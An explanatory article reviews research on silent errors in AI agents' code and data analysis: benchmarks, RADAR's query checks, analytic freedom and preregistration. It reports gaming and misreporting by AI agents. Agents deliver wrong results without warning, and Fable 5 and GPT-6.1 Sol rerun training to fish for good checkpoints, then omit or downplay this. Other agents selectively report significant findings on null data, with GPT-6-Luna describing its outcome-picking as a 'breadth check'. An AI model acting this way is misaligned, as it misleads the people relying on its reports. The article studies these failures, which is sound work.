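The failures are probably not independent, because a vague question can cause both a misreading and a faulty program. The answer would be right 90% of the time if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and 70% if they never overlapped. A perfect program would raise the lower figure to 80% but leave the upper one at 90%, because the model would still misread one question in ten.

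Perfecting the code also helps less as models get better at coding. If the program were right 99% of the time and the other links stayed the same, the answer would be right 80% of the time, and a perfect program would raise that by less than one percentage point.

### Working code that misses the request

Researchers have measured the difference between running and being right for cloud infrastructure code. Engineers can describe the servers, databases and networks they want in a text file, called a template, and a cloud provider builds them from it. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 template-writing tasks. They tried to deploy each template and returned any error messages to the model for another attempt.

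The best performer, Claude 3.5, produced a deployable template on the first attempt in 30.2% of tasks and within 15 attempts in 95.5%. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an engineer listed the components and settings that each request called for. Only 25.5% of Claude 3.5's final templates met the whole list, close to the average of 25.2% across the six models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such requests are often ambiguous, and some of the shortfall may reflect choices that the wording left open. The results are also limited to 2025 models. Still, *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier benchmark, IaC-Eval, where many programs were well formed but incompatible with the required behaviour.

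A clean run can be weaker evidence that a program is right when the model has made repeated attempts. Suppose a model writes 100 first drafts and 50 are right. All 50 of those run, but so do 20 of the wrong ones, so 71% of the drafts that run are right (50 of 70). If the model then reworks the 30 that crashed until they run, but fixes only the crashes, all 100 drafts run and still only 50 are right. A clean run then no longer helps distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. In practice, some repairs also fix the underlying fault, so the share of right drafts would be higher than 50%, but a user needs the full log to see how many attempts came before the last run.

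Repeated attempts do not correct a misread question either. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models 50 bug reports from real Python projects, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a code change in every run, and 44% of its changes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its changes were wrong. The five changes for each of these bugs resembled one another far more than changes for unrelated bugs did, which suggests that the model misread the report in the same way each time. Asking it to state its understanding of the bug before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

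Newer agents still have trouble noticing their own mistakes. *FeatureArc* (2026), whose models include Claude Opus 5.5, had agents build software in successive stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. The agents stopped when their own tests passed, but this was poor evidence that the hidden tests would pass too. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agents did not notice the earlier error and built on top of it.

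## Errors that survive in AI data analysis

Almost any combination of rows, columns and formulas produces a number, so a faulty data analysis often runs without trouble. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, counted how often an agent's analysis goes wrong with no sign of failure. They tested DS-STAR, an agent that writes code, runs it and uses the results to check its own plan, on three benchmarks:

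- KramaBench, 104 questions about data lakes, which are large collections of files in mixed formats, from six fields including archaeology and law;
- DA-Code, 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis;
- DABStep, 450 questions about financial data that require the agent to combine tables with written documents.

DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the 1,054 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no problem. In another 84, it delivered nothing. Of the 970 results it did deliver, 41.8% therefore contained a silent error, although the agent had checked its own work.

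These figures come from one agent running on a low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The audit covered only runs that scored zero, so it left out partly wrong results. But a benchmark that accepts only one answer can mark a defensible analysis as wrong.

### Five types of error

Yan and colleagues assigned each silent error to one main type:

- Wrong scope or selection: the program uses the wrong files, rows, columns or period. For example, someone asks about economic growth and the program uses GDP at current prices, which includes inflation.
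- Wrong transformation: the program combines or reshapes the data incorrectly. One task in the audit was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, and got 25 rows, with every entry in one list paired with every entry in the other.
- Wrong calculation: the program applies the wrong formula to the right data. If one courier delivers 90% of 1,000 parcels on time and another delivers 50% of 10, averaging the two percentages gives 70%, but 89.6% of all the parcels arrived on time.
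- Wrong output: the number is right but its form or unit is not. A rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is one percentage point, and a program that labels it "1%" has changed its meaning.
- Fabricated or unsupported data: the figure does not come from the data. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) describes agents that reported values and patterns after looking at a raw data file, without computing them.

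The join that added 100 to the shop's revenue was a transformation error. Scope errors were the most common type in the audit, affecting 17.6% of delivered results, followed by transformation errors at 12.4%. The other three types together affected about 12% of results.

These types describe what is wrong with the analysis, but not whether the agent misunderstood the task. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) has a separate category for cases where the agent understood the task and chose the right data and method but wrote the wrong code. Its examples include sorting a ranking in the wrong direction, joining tables on the wrong column, and searching for the most similar items without excluding the item itself. A reader who knows the method can find these mistakes in the code, but a misunderstanding is harder to find because the code may do exactly what the agent intended.

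### How RADAR checks an analysis while it runs

Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that compares an agent's choices with recorded facts about the data. Before the analysis starts, RADAR records the files' columns, typical values and locations, and how much of each file it has read. For each question, it retrieves the files most likely to matter and gives the agent excerpts marked with their source.

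The agent then uses eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, running an SQL query, running Python and submitting an answer. For each query, the agent must name the input tables and the result, so RADAR can compare the query with its information about those tables before running it.

Suppose the agent wants sales in the United States and filters a column for "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". An ordinary database would return no rows, and a careless program might report sales of zero. RADAR rejects the query and returns the two actual values. It does so only if it has a complete list of the column's values, which it tests with this condition:

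0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of distinct non-blank values in the column, τ is the maximum length of a list RADAR will collect, and L is the list it has. The second part of the condition requires L to contain every value exactly once. If RADAR has read only the first few rows, the condition fails and the query goes ahead, because a country missing from those rows may appear further down.

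RADAR also rejects a query that uses a column none of its tables contain. If a query joins two tables without a rule for matching rows, the agent must supply one or state that it wants every combination. This requirement would have prevented the 25-row ranking. If a join or filter returns nothing, RADAR accepts the result, because an empty result is sometimes right, but sends the agent details of the values involved. When the agent submits its answer, RADAR checks that the answer has the declared type and includes any required files.

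| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a silent error | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Transformation errors, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Scope or selection errors, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| KramaBench score | 48.4% | 72.3% |
| DA-Code score | 46.4% | 52.9% |
| DABStep score | 32.9% | 52.4% |

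Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Output errors also fell, by 45.7%, which fits with RADAR's check on the final answer.

The checks on the agent's queries account for only part of the improvement. Showing the agent the right evidence at the start mattered at least as much. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, along with the feedback and automatic repairs that go with them, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they left the checks on but gave the agent only basic information about the files at the start, silent errors rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made.

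### Why scope errors resist

RADAR can show that a filter uses a value that doesn't exist, but most scope errors select data that does exist. If the shop owner asks for March sales, the program might select orders placed in March or orders paid for in March. Both columns contain valid dates and both queries return sensible totals, so neither choice conflicts with the tables. If the program chose the wrong one, a check could find the error only by interpreting the question correctly, which the agent failed to do.

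As the other errors fall, scope errors make up more of what remains. They were 42% of DS-STAR's silent errors and 56% of RADAR's.

Scope errors are easier to prevent when the difficulty lies in the data's labels and someone can explain them. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. Eurostat stores its figures under short codes, and a single dataset can contain several measures of the same thing. Each question named the dataset to use. The model answered every question three times under each of four conditions:

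| Condition | Programs that ran | Fully correct answers | Silent errors among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 71 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 64.8% |
| Question and a card explaining the dataset's codes and units | 69 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 33.3% |
| Card, and up to two retries with error messages | 90 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 23.3% |
| Card, and up to two retries without error messages | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 20.7% |

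The card cut the number of answers with wrong filters from 39 to 4. Retries then raised the number of correct answers, but including the error message made no measurable difference compared with sending the same request again. A second attempt often avoided the fault without it. A message about a crash also doesn't show whether the program selected the right unemployment rate.

After the filters improved, most of the remaining errors were in the unit or the layout of the answer. In an earlier version of the experiment, the test itself caused some errors. The scoring program required a particular label for each entry in a ranking and a particular form for units, either codes or words, but Necula had not told the model which to use. Correcting those instructions raised the score in the condition with error messages by 23.4 percentage points.

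An owner who wants fewer scope errors can write down what each column means, which rows count and what the answer should look like. This works better for official statistics, which come with published definitions, than for a shop's own files, where perhaps only the person who set up a column knows what it means.

### Missing expertise in astrophysics

Specialist software poses a similar problem, because a program can call it correctly and still use the wrong units. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, tested CMBAgent, a system of cooperating AI agents for astrophysics, on 18 tasks. Fourteen required calculations with CAMB, a standard program for modelling the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The researchers ran each of these ten times under three conditions. A run that produced no valid output scored zero. For the others, the score was

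score = accuracy of the settings × accuracy of the resulting curve

with each factor between 0 and 1.

| System | Runs with valid output | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CMBAgent with CAMB's documentation | 96% | 0.85 |
| CMBAgent without the documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, one attempt | 9% | about 0 |

The system without documentation usually produced a valid-looking curve, but the curve was rarely right. In about 47% of its runs, the settings were close enough but the calculation was wrong. GPT-4o-mini on its own mostly failed to produce valid output, so its errors were easier to see.

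Even with the documentation, two tasks went wrong almost every time. In one, most programs left out a setting that controls the output's scale, so their results were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the program correctly calculated a value for each angular scale on the sky but then averaged them all into a single number. The documentation did not explain which units or final processing these tasks needed.

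The other four tasks were research problems that required fitting a physical model to real observations. Such a fit produces a posterior, a range of values with a probability for each, given the data and the assumptions made beforehand. If the data provide little information about a quantity, its posterior mostly reflects those assumptions, and a careful analyst would point this out.

One task used observations of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the rate at which the universe is expanding. The agent estimated the dark energy share at 0.722, almost identical to the published 0.720. Rawat and Flek explain that the data cannot determine the expansion rate without a separate measurement of distance. The agent had assumed a rate between 50 and 90, and its posterior reflected that range, but the agent reported the result as a measurement. The prompt had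 asked for both quantities, so the agent's fault was failing to warn that the data could not determine the expansion rate.

In another task, the agent estimated the mass of the dark matter halo around a galaxy. Its five runs gave answers that differed by a factor of about 800, and three implied a physically implausible halo. In one run, the agent noted that the range of possible values was unusually wide, but it never warned that any of its estimates were unreliable.

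A third task was to find the planet mass at which the relation between mass and radius changes. Two runs gave 127 and 118 Earth masses, close to the published 127, while another gave 203. The AI reported each figure confidently, so someone who ran the analysis only once would have had no reason to doubt the result. Running it again would have been enough to show a problem.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models know far more about scientific software. The improvement from 0.15 to 0.85 also shows that much of the trouble was missing information. But a program's documentation doesn't cover whether the data are strong enough to answer the question, so failures to notice weak data may last longer.

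### Hidden assumptions in data preparation

Turning raw files into clean tables for analysis depends on assumptions about what the files contain. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, give the example of a file listing the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each row holds a date and one text string with all the companies' stock symbols, separated by commas. A model that expected one symbol per column kept rewriting its code until it ran out of attempts. The researchers point out that a program that read only the first symbol in each row would have been worse, because it would have produced a tidy table of monthly returns for one company, labelled as the whole index.

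The benchmark DiscRun-Bench scores warnings separately from the data because a warning can alert the user to an assumption. It has ten sets of files with known hazards, such as missing sources, mixed units or a list of companies that leaves out those that later failed. Some prompts name a hazard and others ask only for clean data, so the benchmark can distinguish an agent that can't handle a problem from one that doesn't notice it.

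Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together failed to mention units that needed converting in only 1 of 38 cases. But when the documentation supplied with the data described a different format from the files, they failed to mention it in 36 of 37 cases. Unit problems are a well-known trap, while noticing a mismatch requires comparing two sources that the agent has no particular reason to doubt.

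Chen and Arifuzzaman then added a planning step for Haiku 4.5, the smaller model. A separate call to the model first listed the goals, the likely input files and the topics the answer should cover. The share of relevant hazards mentioned in the final answer rose from 0.74 to 0.90, above the 0.85 that Sonnet 4.6 achieved without the planning step. The average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, though part of that gain came from a more tolerant program for reading submitted answers. Letting the model check its finished work and try again contributed only about 6% of the gain.

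Haiku already mentioned most of the hazards, and under the new procedure it mentioned many of those it had missed, which suggests that Haiku could recognise them. The same procedure did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The benchmark detects warnings by searching for keywords, so it may miss an unusually worded warning. Still, asking an agent to list its assumptions before it writes code takes very little extra work.

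### A clinical analysis with a known answer

Silent errors are hard to study in realistic work because most analyses have no answer key. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) addresses this by using a published study with public data and code, which followed 7,802 eyes treated for an age-related disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data without the original code and examined five stages: choosing a question, planning the statistics, selecting the patients, running the analysis and writing up the results.

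The agent ran 27 times. In nine runs it only proposed research questions. In nine it received the aims of the study, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the other nine it carried out a detailed plan it was given. Each group included three runs in a chat window and three in each of two modes that gave the agent more freedom to act.

All nine plans used the right statistical methods, and the 17 completed analyses gave nearly identical estimates of how long patients took to reach good vision, about 2.03 years. The first problems came from decisions made in the code.

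All six chat and coding runs that wrote their own plans selected 5,794 eyes for the first analysis, whereas the published study had 5,978. Their programs excluded eyes exactly on the boundary of a selection rule, which the original analysis included. The six runs were independent, so a researcher who compared them would probably have found their agreement reassuring.

The detailed plan fixed the selection in seven of the eight runs that finished, but another error appeared. The plan included an instruction, with an explanation, to leave the number of injections out of the main model. The agent built the data structure described in the plan but still included the number of injections in the model. In the published analysis, eyes that started with vision five letters better on an eye chart reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. In four of the eight runs, the estimate was only 22% to 26%.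 The researchers suggest that models reproduce what a plan describes more reliably than they follow an instruction to leave something out.

A good plan did not guarantee good code. One of the two best plans led to a program that crashed, and the other led to a program that included injections the plan had excluded. The vaguest plan led to a program with the right number of eyes. Nine plans are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that someone has to compare the model formula in the code with the plan.

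In one run, the agent made a more serious mistake. It used Python instead of R, the language of the original analysis, and divided the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, producing 83,088 rows where the original had 35,949. This inflated a measure of how well the model ranks patients from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better. The effect of starting vision on how long good vision lasted was also reversed, and the agent's summary reported this as a paradoxical finding. An eye doctor might have suspected an error, and a statistician could have found the cause by comparing row counts.

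Later checks showed that the reference analysis was flawed too, because some of its variables broke an assumption of the statistical model. None of the agent's original runs tested for this, but when the researchers explicitly asked for diagnostic tests, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 runs. As with the hazards that Haiku initially missed, the agent could do the check once prompted.

### Which errors have faded

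Scores on these benchmarks have risen quickly. *KRAMABENCH* (Lai et al., 2026) reported that the best system answered 55% of the questions correctly, and 62% when given exactly the right files. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured 82% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81% for GPT-6 Astra and 79% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Human experts had scored 77%. On four other sets of data questions, the same three models scored between 46% and 72%.

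When *DABstep* (2025) introduced the DABStep benchmark, the best agents scored 14.55%. RADAR scored 52.4% with a low-cost model. It beat DS-STAR only on the hard questions, by 47.1% to 22.8%, and did slightly worse on the easy ones, at 80.6% against 86.1%. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has since stopped validating new entries ahead of a second version. On DA-Code, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports about 56% for GPT-5.4 and 17% to 25% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano, depending on the agent software. The newer *DSAgentBench* has 275 tasks covering whole data-science projects on a working computer. Its strongest agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7%.

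A rising score doesn't show which errors have gone. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, provide better evidence. Their benchmark places an agent among an average of 980 files and leaves it to find the relevant ones. They sorted a random sample of 200 failures by cause for GPT-5.5 and the weaker Kimi-K2.6, using the same agent software. Multiplying each cause's share of the failures by the model's overall failure rate gives an estimate of how often it spoils a task:

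| Cause of failure | Kimi-K2.6, share of all tasks | GPT-5.5, share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing files | 22.9% | 13.3% |
| Crash, timeout or missing software | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Wrong analysis logic | 19.5% | 17.7% |
| Misread question or data | 6.7% | 6.6% |
| All causes | 56.2% | 40.3% |

The stronger model's code crashed far less often, and the model was much better at finding files. It misread questions about as often as the weaker one and was only slightly less likely to write the wrong analysis, though the sample is too small to measure small differences. Most of the progress was in reducing failures that leave some trace, such as a crash or a missing file.

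How much it helps to find the right files varies with the task. In a harder part of the same benchmark, where each task has about 1,400 files, supplying the right ones raised GPT-5.5's score from 44.5% to 68.9%. By contrast, *SANA* (2026) reports that on KramaBench, replacing the file search of two small OpenAI models with an ideal one raised their scores by only 2.4 and 6.0 points, while replacing their data analysis with an ideal one raised them by 24.1 and 14.5 points. RADAR also gained little on KramaBench from having the right files, with its score rising from 72.3% to 74.7%.

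Sourati and colleagues studied how seven models worked, as well as how often they were right. The three strongest nearly always opened the data and based most of their answers on what their programs returned. GPT-5.5 answered without using any tool on 54% of the tasks, despite an instruction to compute its values from the data, and scored only 22% on KramaBench. Across all the models, answers given without looking at the data were right 7% of the time, compared with 44% when the model had looked. Guessing is therefore a problem with particular models, and the strongest ones in this comparison rarely do it.

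Strong and weak models failed in similar ways once they had looked at the data. They most often chose the wrong part of the data or misread a document, and seldom made arithmetic mistakes. Sourati and colleagues tried three common ways of organising an agent's work, and none eliminated these errors. One split the work among several agents and used another model to check each result. For the three strongest models, the checker approved 87% of the wrong answers.

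A written description of the data, similar in purpose to the card in Necula's experiment, helped weaker models but gave the strongest ones no gain overall, and it made them look at the data less often. In runs where they stopped looking, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. The researchers examined 100 answers that had been right without the description and were wrong with it. The description had misled the model in only two of them, and in 25 the model had stopped checking.

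## When several sound programs give different answers

Two programs can read the same file, contain no mistakes and still print different numbers, because most questions leave some choices to whoever writes the program. Researchers call this analytic freedom. The choices usually include which records to exclude, how to define the outcome, which other factors (covariates) to adjust for, and which family of statistical model to fit. Rerunning one program reproduces its number but doesn't show what other choices would have given.

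### Sixteen analyses of one file

Suppose the shop owner's order file also records dispatch dates and destinations. Someone who wants to know whether the new courier is faster has to make at least four choices, each with two reasonable options:

- leave out parcels that have not arrived, or count the days they have been on the road so far;
- start the clock when the customer orders, or when the shop dispatches the parcel;
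- compare all orders, or adjust for the region they went to;
- compare means, or compare medians.

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 analyses. With invented but plausible numbers, the change in delivery time might look like this:

| | Mean, all orders | Mean, adjusted for region | Median, all orders | Median, adjusted for region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undelivered left out, clock from order | −12% | −8% | −14% | −10% |
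| Undelivered left out, clock from dispatch | −9% | −5% | −11% | −7% |
| Undelivered counted, clock from order | −6% | −2% | −8% | −4% |
| Undelivered counted, clock from dispatch | −3% | +1% | −5% | −1% |

An honest analyst could report a 14% fall or a 1% rise. Ten such choices would give 1,024 analyses.

### Human teams with the same data

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn et al. (2018) gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, each team commented on every other team's methods without seeing the results, and could then revise its own approach.

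The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. "Significant" usually means that a result at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. The 29 teams used 21 different sets of covariates.

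Brain imaging gives analysts even more choices, because scans go through many processing steps before anyone tests a hypothesis. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams processed the data in the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, where the most possible is half.

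Some of the disagreement may come from teams understanding the question differently. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argue in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that this happened with the football data. When they reanalysed the data with a precise definition of the quantity to estimate, the results fell within a narrow range.

### Many AI analysts

AI agents make that idea easier to test. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 analyses with four models and told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. The agents analyzed the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American survey data about television news and political views. One of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited each run and rejected those with invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity, which left 3,303.

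The sound runs still disagreed, with estimates on the survey data ranging from negative to positive. So defining the quantity exactly does not remove all the spread, at least for these models, because the agents still chose their own covariates, regression methods and ways of combining survey years.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that even a single model with fixed settings can give different results between identical runs, and it recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. It tested only one task, and the models wrote their code in a single attempt.

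Bertran and colleagues also varied how they described the hypothesis to the agents. Calling it plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, but encouraging agents to search for support had a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than under the sceptical description. The auditor rejected 57% of the strongly encouraged runs, compared with 23% of those with a neutral prompt. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it.

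Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that an opinion alone could change the answer an AI agent reported. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

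The two groups began with nearly identical results, which diverged as they explored. After seeing a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible. The gap widened further when agents chose which model to report, because they tended to pick one closer to their assigned belief than the average of those they had just fitted. A reviewer who saw only the report had little to object to. Across the study's four questions, 86% of the reports passed a review by another model, and most human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40.

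This effect has faded in newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results with Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

### When the request is for a finding

A request for a strong result still has a large effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a 2,000-participant trial of an employment programme that had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the simulated trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

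The trial recorded nine outcomes at two dates, which gives 18 possible tests. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would come out significant with no real effect would be

1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

The outcomes in a real trial overlap, which lowers this figure, but an agent can raise it again by trying subgroups and different regressions. The error came from choosing the program after seeing its result, not from the agents' code. In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' programs on fresh data with no effect, and the programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about what a sound test should give.

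People selectively reported analyses long before there were AI agents. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a food laboratory at Cornell University that reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared, then reported those effects. Journals retracted eighteen of the laboratory's papers.

A program that uses a language model to label texts adds two more choices, the model and the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined comparisons in which the true labels showed no significant difference. In 69.7% of these comparisons, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference, even with only the seven best models tested.

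### Reruns and the best of many

Selection can also happen with only one analysis, if chance affects its result. For example, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was the improvement achieved by a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

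When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that had come out well. In its record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol did not mention them at all. Once Owen and Bye discounted the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human paper's gain after an adjustment for its slower training.

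Reporting only the best of several runs can make a useless method look helpful. If such a method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. Anyone who reruns the winning code with the same random seed may get 51.5 again. The reported score is accurate, but the claim that the method helps is false.

Keeping the best of several attempts can be reasonable. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a few attempts are enough to find a good product, provided someone first checks that each attempt followed the rules, but ranking the methods takes tens of runs. The paper also reports tests of the products on a later year of data, which showed how much the year used for tuning had overstated the gains.

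Agents may also mistake luck for progress without meaning to select anything. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents built later experiments on 91% of the results they took for improvements, but only 16% of those results beat their best so far. In a chip design task, they built on 52%, and 29% were real improvements. This was visible in the logs, but a final report would probably describe only the last design.

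### Fixing the plan in advance

The oldest remedy is to choose the analysis before seeing the data, often by filing a dated plan, a practice called preregistration. The shop owner would make the four choices before the program opened the order file. A valid test chosen this way gives a false positive at most 5% of the time.

A detailed plan also reduces the spread of answers. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the 29 football teams and allowed them to depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate.

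A plan fixed in advance prevents anyone from responding to what the data show. If the owner had not thought about undelivered parcels, the plan would not cover them. Gunsilius and colleagues add that a complete plan removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. A compromise is to explore half of the data freely and test the chosen analysis on the other half, but each half then gives less certain answers.

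A plan written in advance can show that the results did not influence its choices, but not that the choices were right. If the data already exist, a date on the plan does not show even that, because an agent can run all sixteen analyses in minutes and then write the plan. For studies that use a language model to produce or label data, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* suggests committing to a model that is not yet available, since nobody can try out prompts on it beforehand.

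### Running every defensible analysis

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable analyses and report the full range of results instead of choosing one. In the owner's table, 15 of the 16 analyses show faster deliveries. The choice that matters most is how to treat undelivered parcels, which the owner could look into further.

Miao and colleagues had agents do this for the immigration question. The agents produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, using about $100 of computing, and 71% of these analyses gave a negative estimate. The most important choice was how to measure immigration. Counting the immigrants already living in a country favoured negative estimates, while counting new arrivals favoured positive ones. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, which reflects only sampling uncertainty.

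They also propose a number, the m-value, that shows how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses:

m = 2 × min(share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If the courier company advertised the 14% fall, m would be 2 × 1/16 = 0.125, because one of the 16 results is at or below it. When Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the immigration analyses by human researchers, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, although only 5% would if the researchers had picked analyses at random from the range.

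Someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. Miao and colleagues' human reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Lists of choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the fixed list used to classify them, and that one of these changed a conclusion. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme views would shift the range, and with it every m-value, even if the data and the reported analysis stayed the same.

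Agreement among most of the analyses is also not evidence in itself that they are right. If the slowest parcels are still on the road, the eight analyses that leave them out are all biased in the same direction. The analysis with the unusual result may be the only one that handles the problem properly.

### Logging every run

Keeping a log of every analysis an agent tried takes almost no effort. Reading it takes longer, but the reader may find entries that conflict with the agent's own account. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with its most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and described this as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate".

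Knowing that an agent selected its result does not show how much to discount it. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this by running the agent again on many random subsets of the data and recording how often it chooses the same analysis:

corrected p = p × λ

λ = (chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is this low or lower) / (overall chance of choosing it)

For the immigration result, λ was 2.42, so the p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030 and the result stayed significant. In the simulated trials of the employment programme, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

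Correcting the immigration result alone took 1,000 further agent runs. The corrected test also misses more real effects than a test planned in advance. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the simulated programme a modest effect on employment, the planned test detected it 78.8% of the time, and the corrected test gave a significant result 49.5% of the time. The correction assumes that the agent's code is right and that the agent describes its analysis accurately.

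If the shop owner dislikes the first answer and asks again with different wording, the log of the second request will look complete even though it omits the first. A reader needs the earlier requests as well, and Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

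## Whether the reported answer matches what the program returned

A log records what each program returned, but the shop owner will usually read only the summary that the model writes afterwards. The summary is faithful if its answer and explanation match what the program did and returned. It can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check:

- The answer differs from the output. The program prints a fall of 12% and the model writes 21%.
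- The program did not produce the answer. The model settles on 12%, then writes a program that prints 12% without opening the order file.
- A number belongs to a different calculation from the one named beside it. The model writes that the median delivery time was 4.4 days, but 4.4 was the mean.

### Who writes the answer

In PAL, the reported answer always matches the program's output because it is the output. This doesn't guarantee that the program did the calculation. If a model works out in prose that a bakery has 62 loaves left and then writes `print(62)`, the answer matches the output, but running the program didn't check the calculation.

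When an agent writes the answer itself, the program's output, the question and the agent's earlier reasoning all influence what it writes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests how closely models follow their intermediate work when a fixed rule determines the answer from it. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and then gives the total score. The researchers checked whether the score equalled the sum of the model's marks, then changed some of the marks and asked for the score again.

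Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 open models, gave a score that matched its marks 83% of the time before the marks were altered, and its score matched both before and after the change 70% of the time. In another task, where the model wrote out a program's steps and then stated its result, the figures were 74% and 16%, probably because the model could work out the result from the code and disregard the altered steps.

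The researchers then had eight models pass their marks or steps to a tool that applied the rule, and counted the tool's result as the answer. In most cases the gap between the two figures shrank to less than three percentage points. Anyone who builds a system around an agent can do the same by having the program print the final figure and the system copy it into the summary.

### When the model overrules the interpreter

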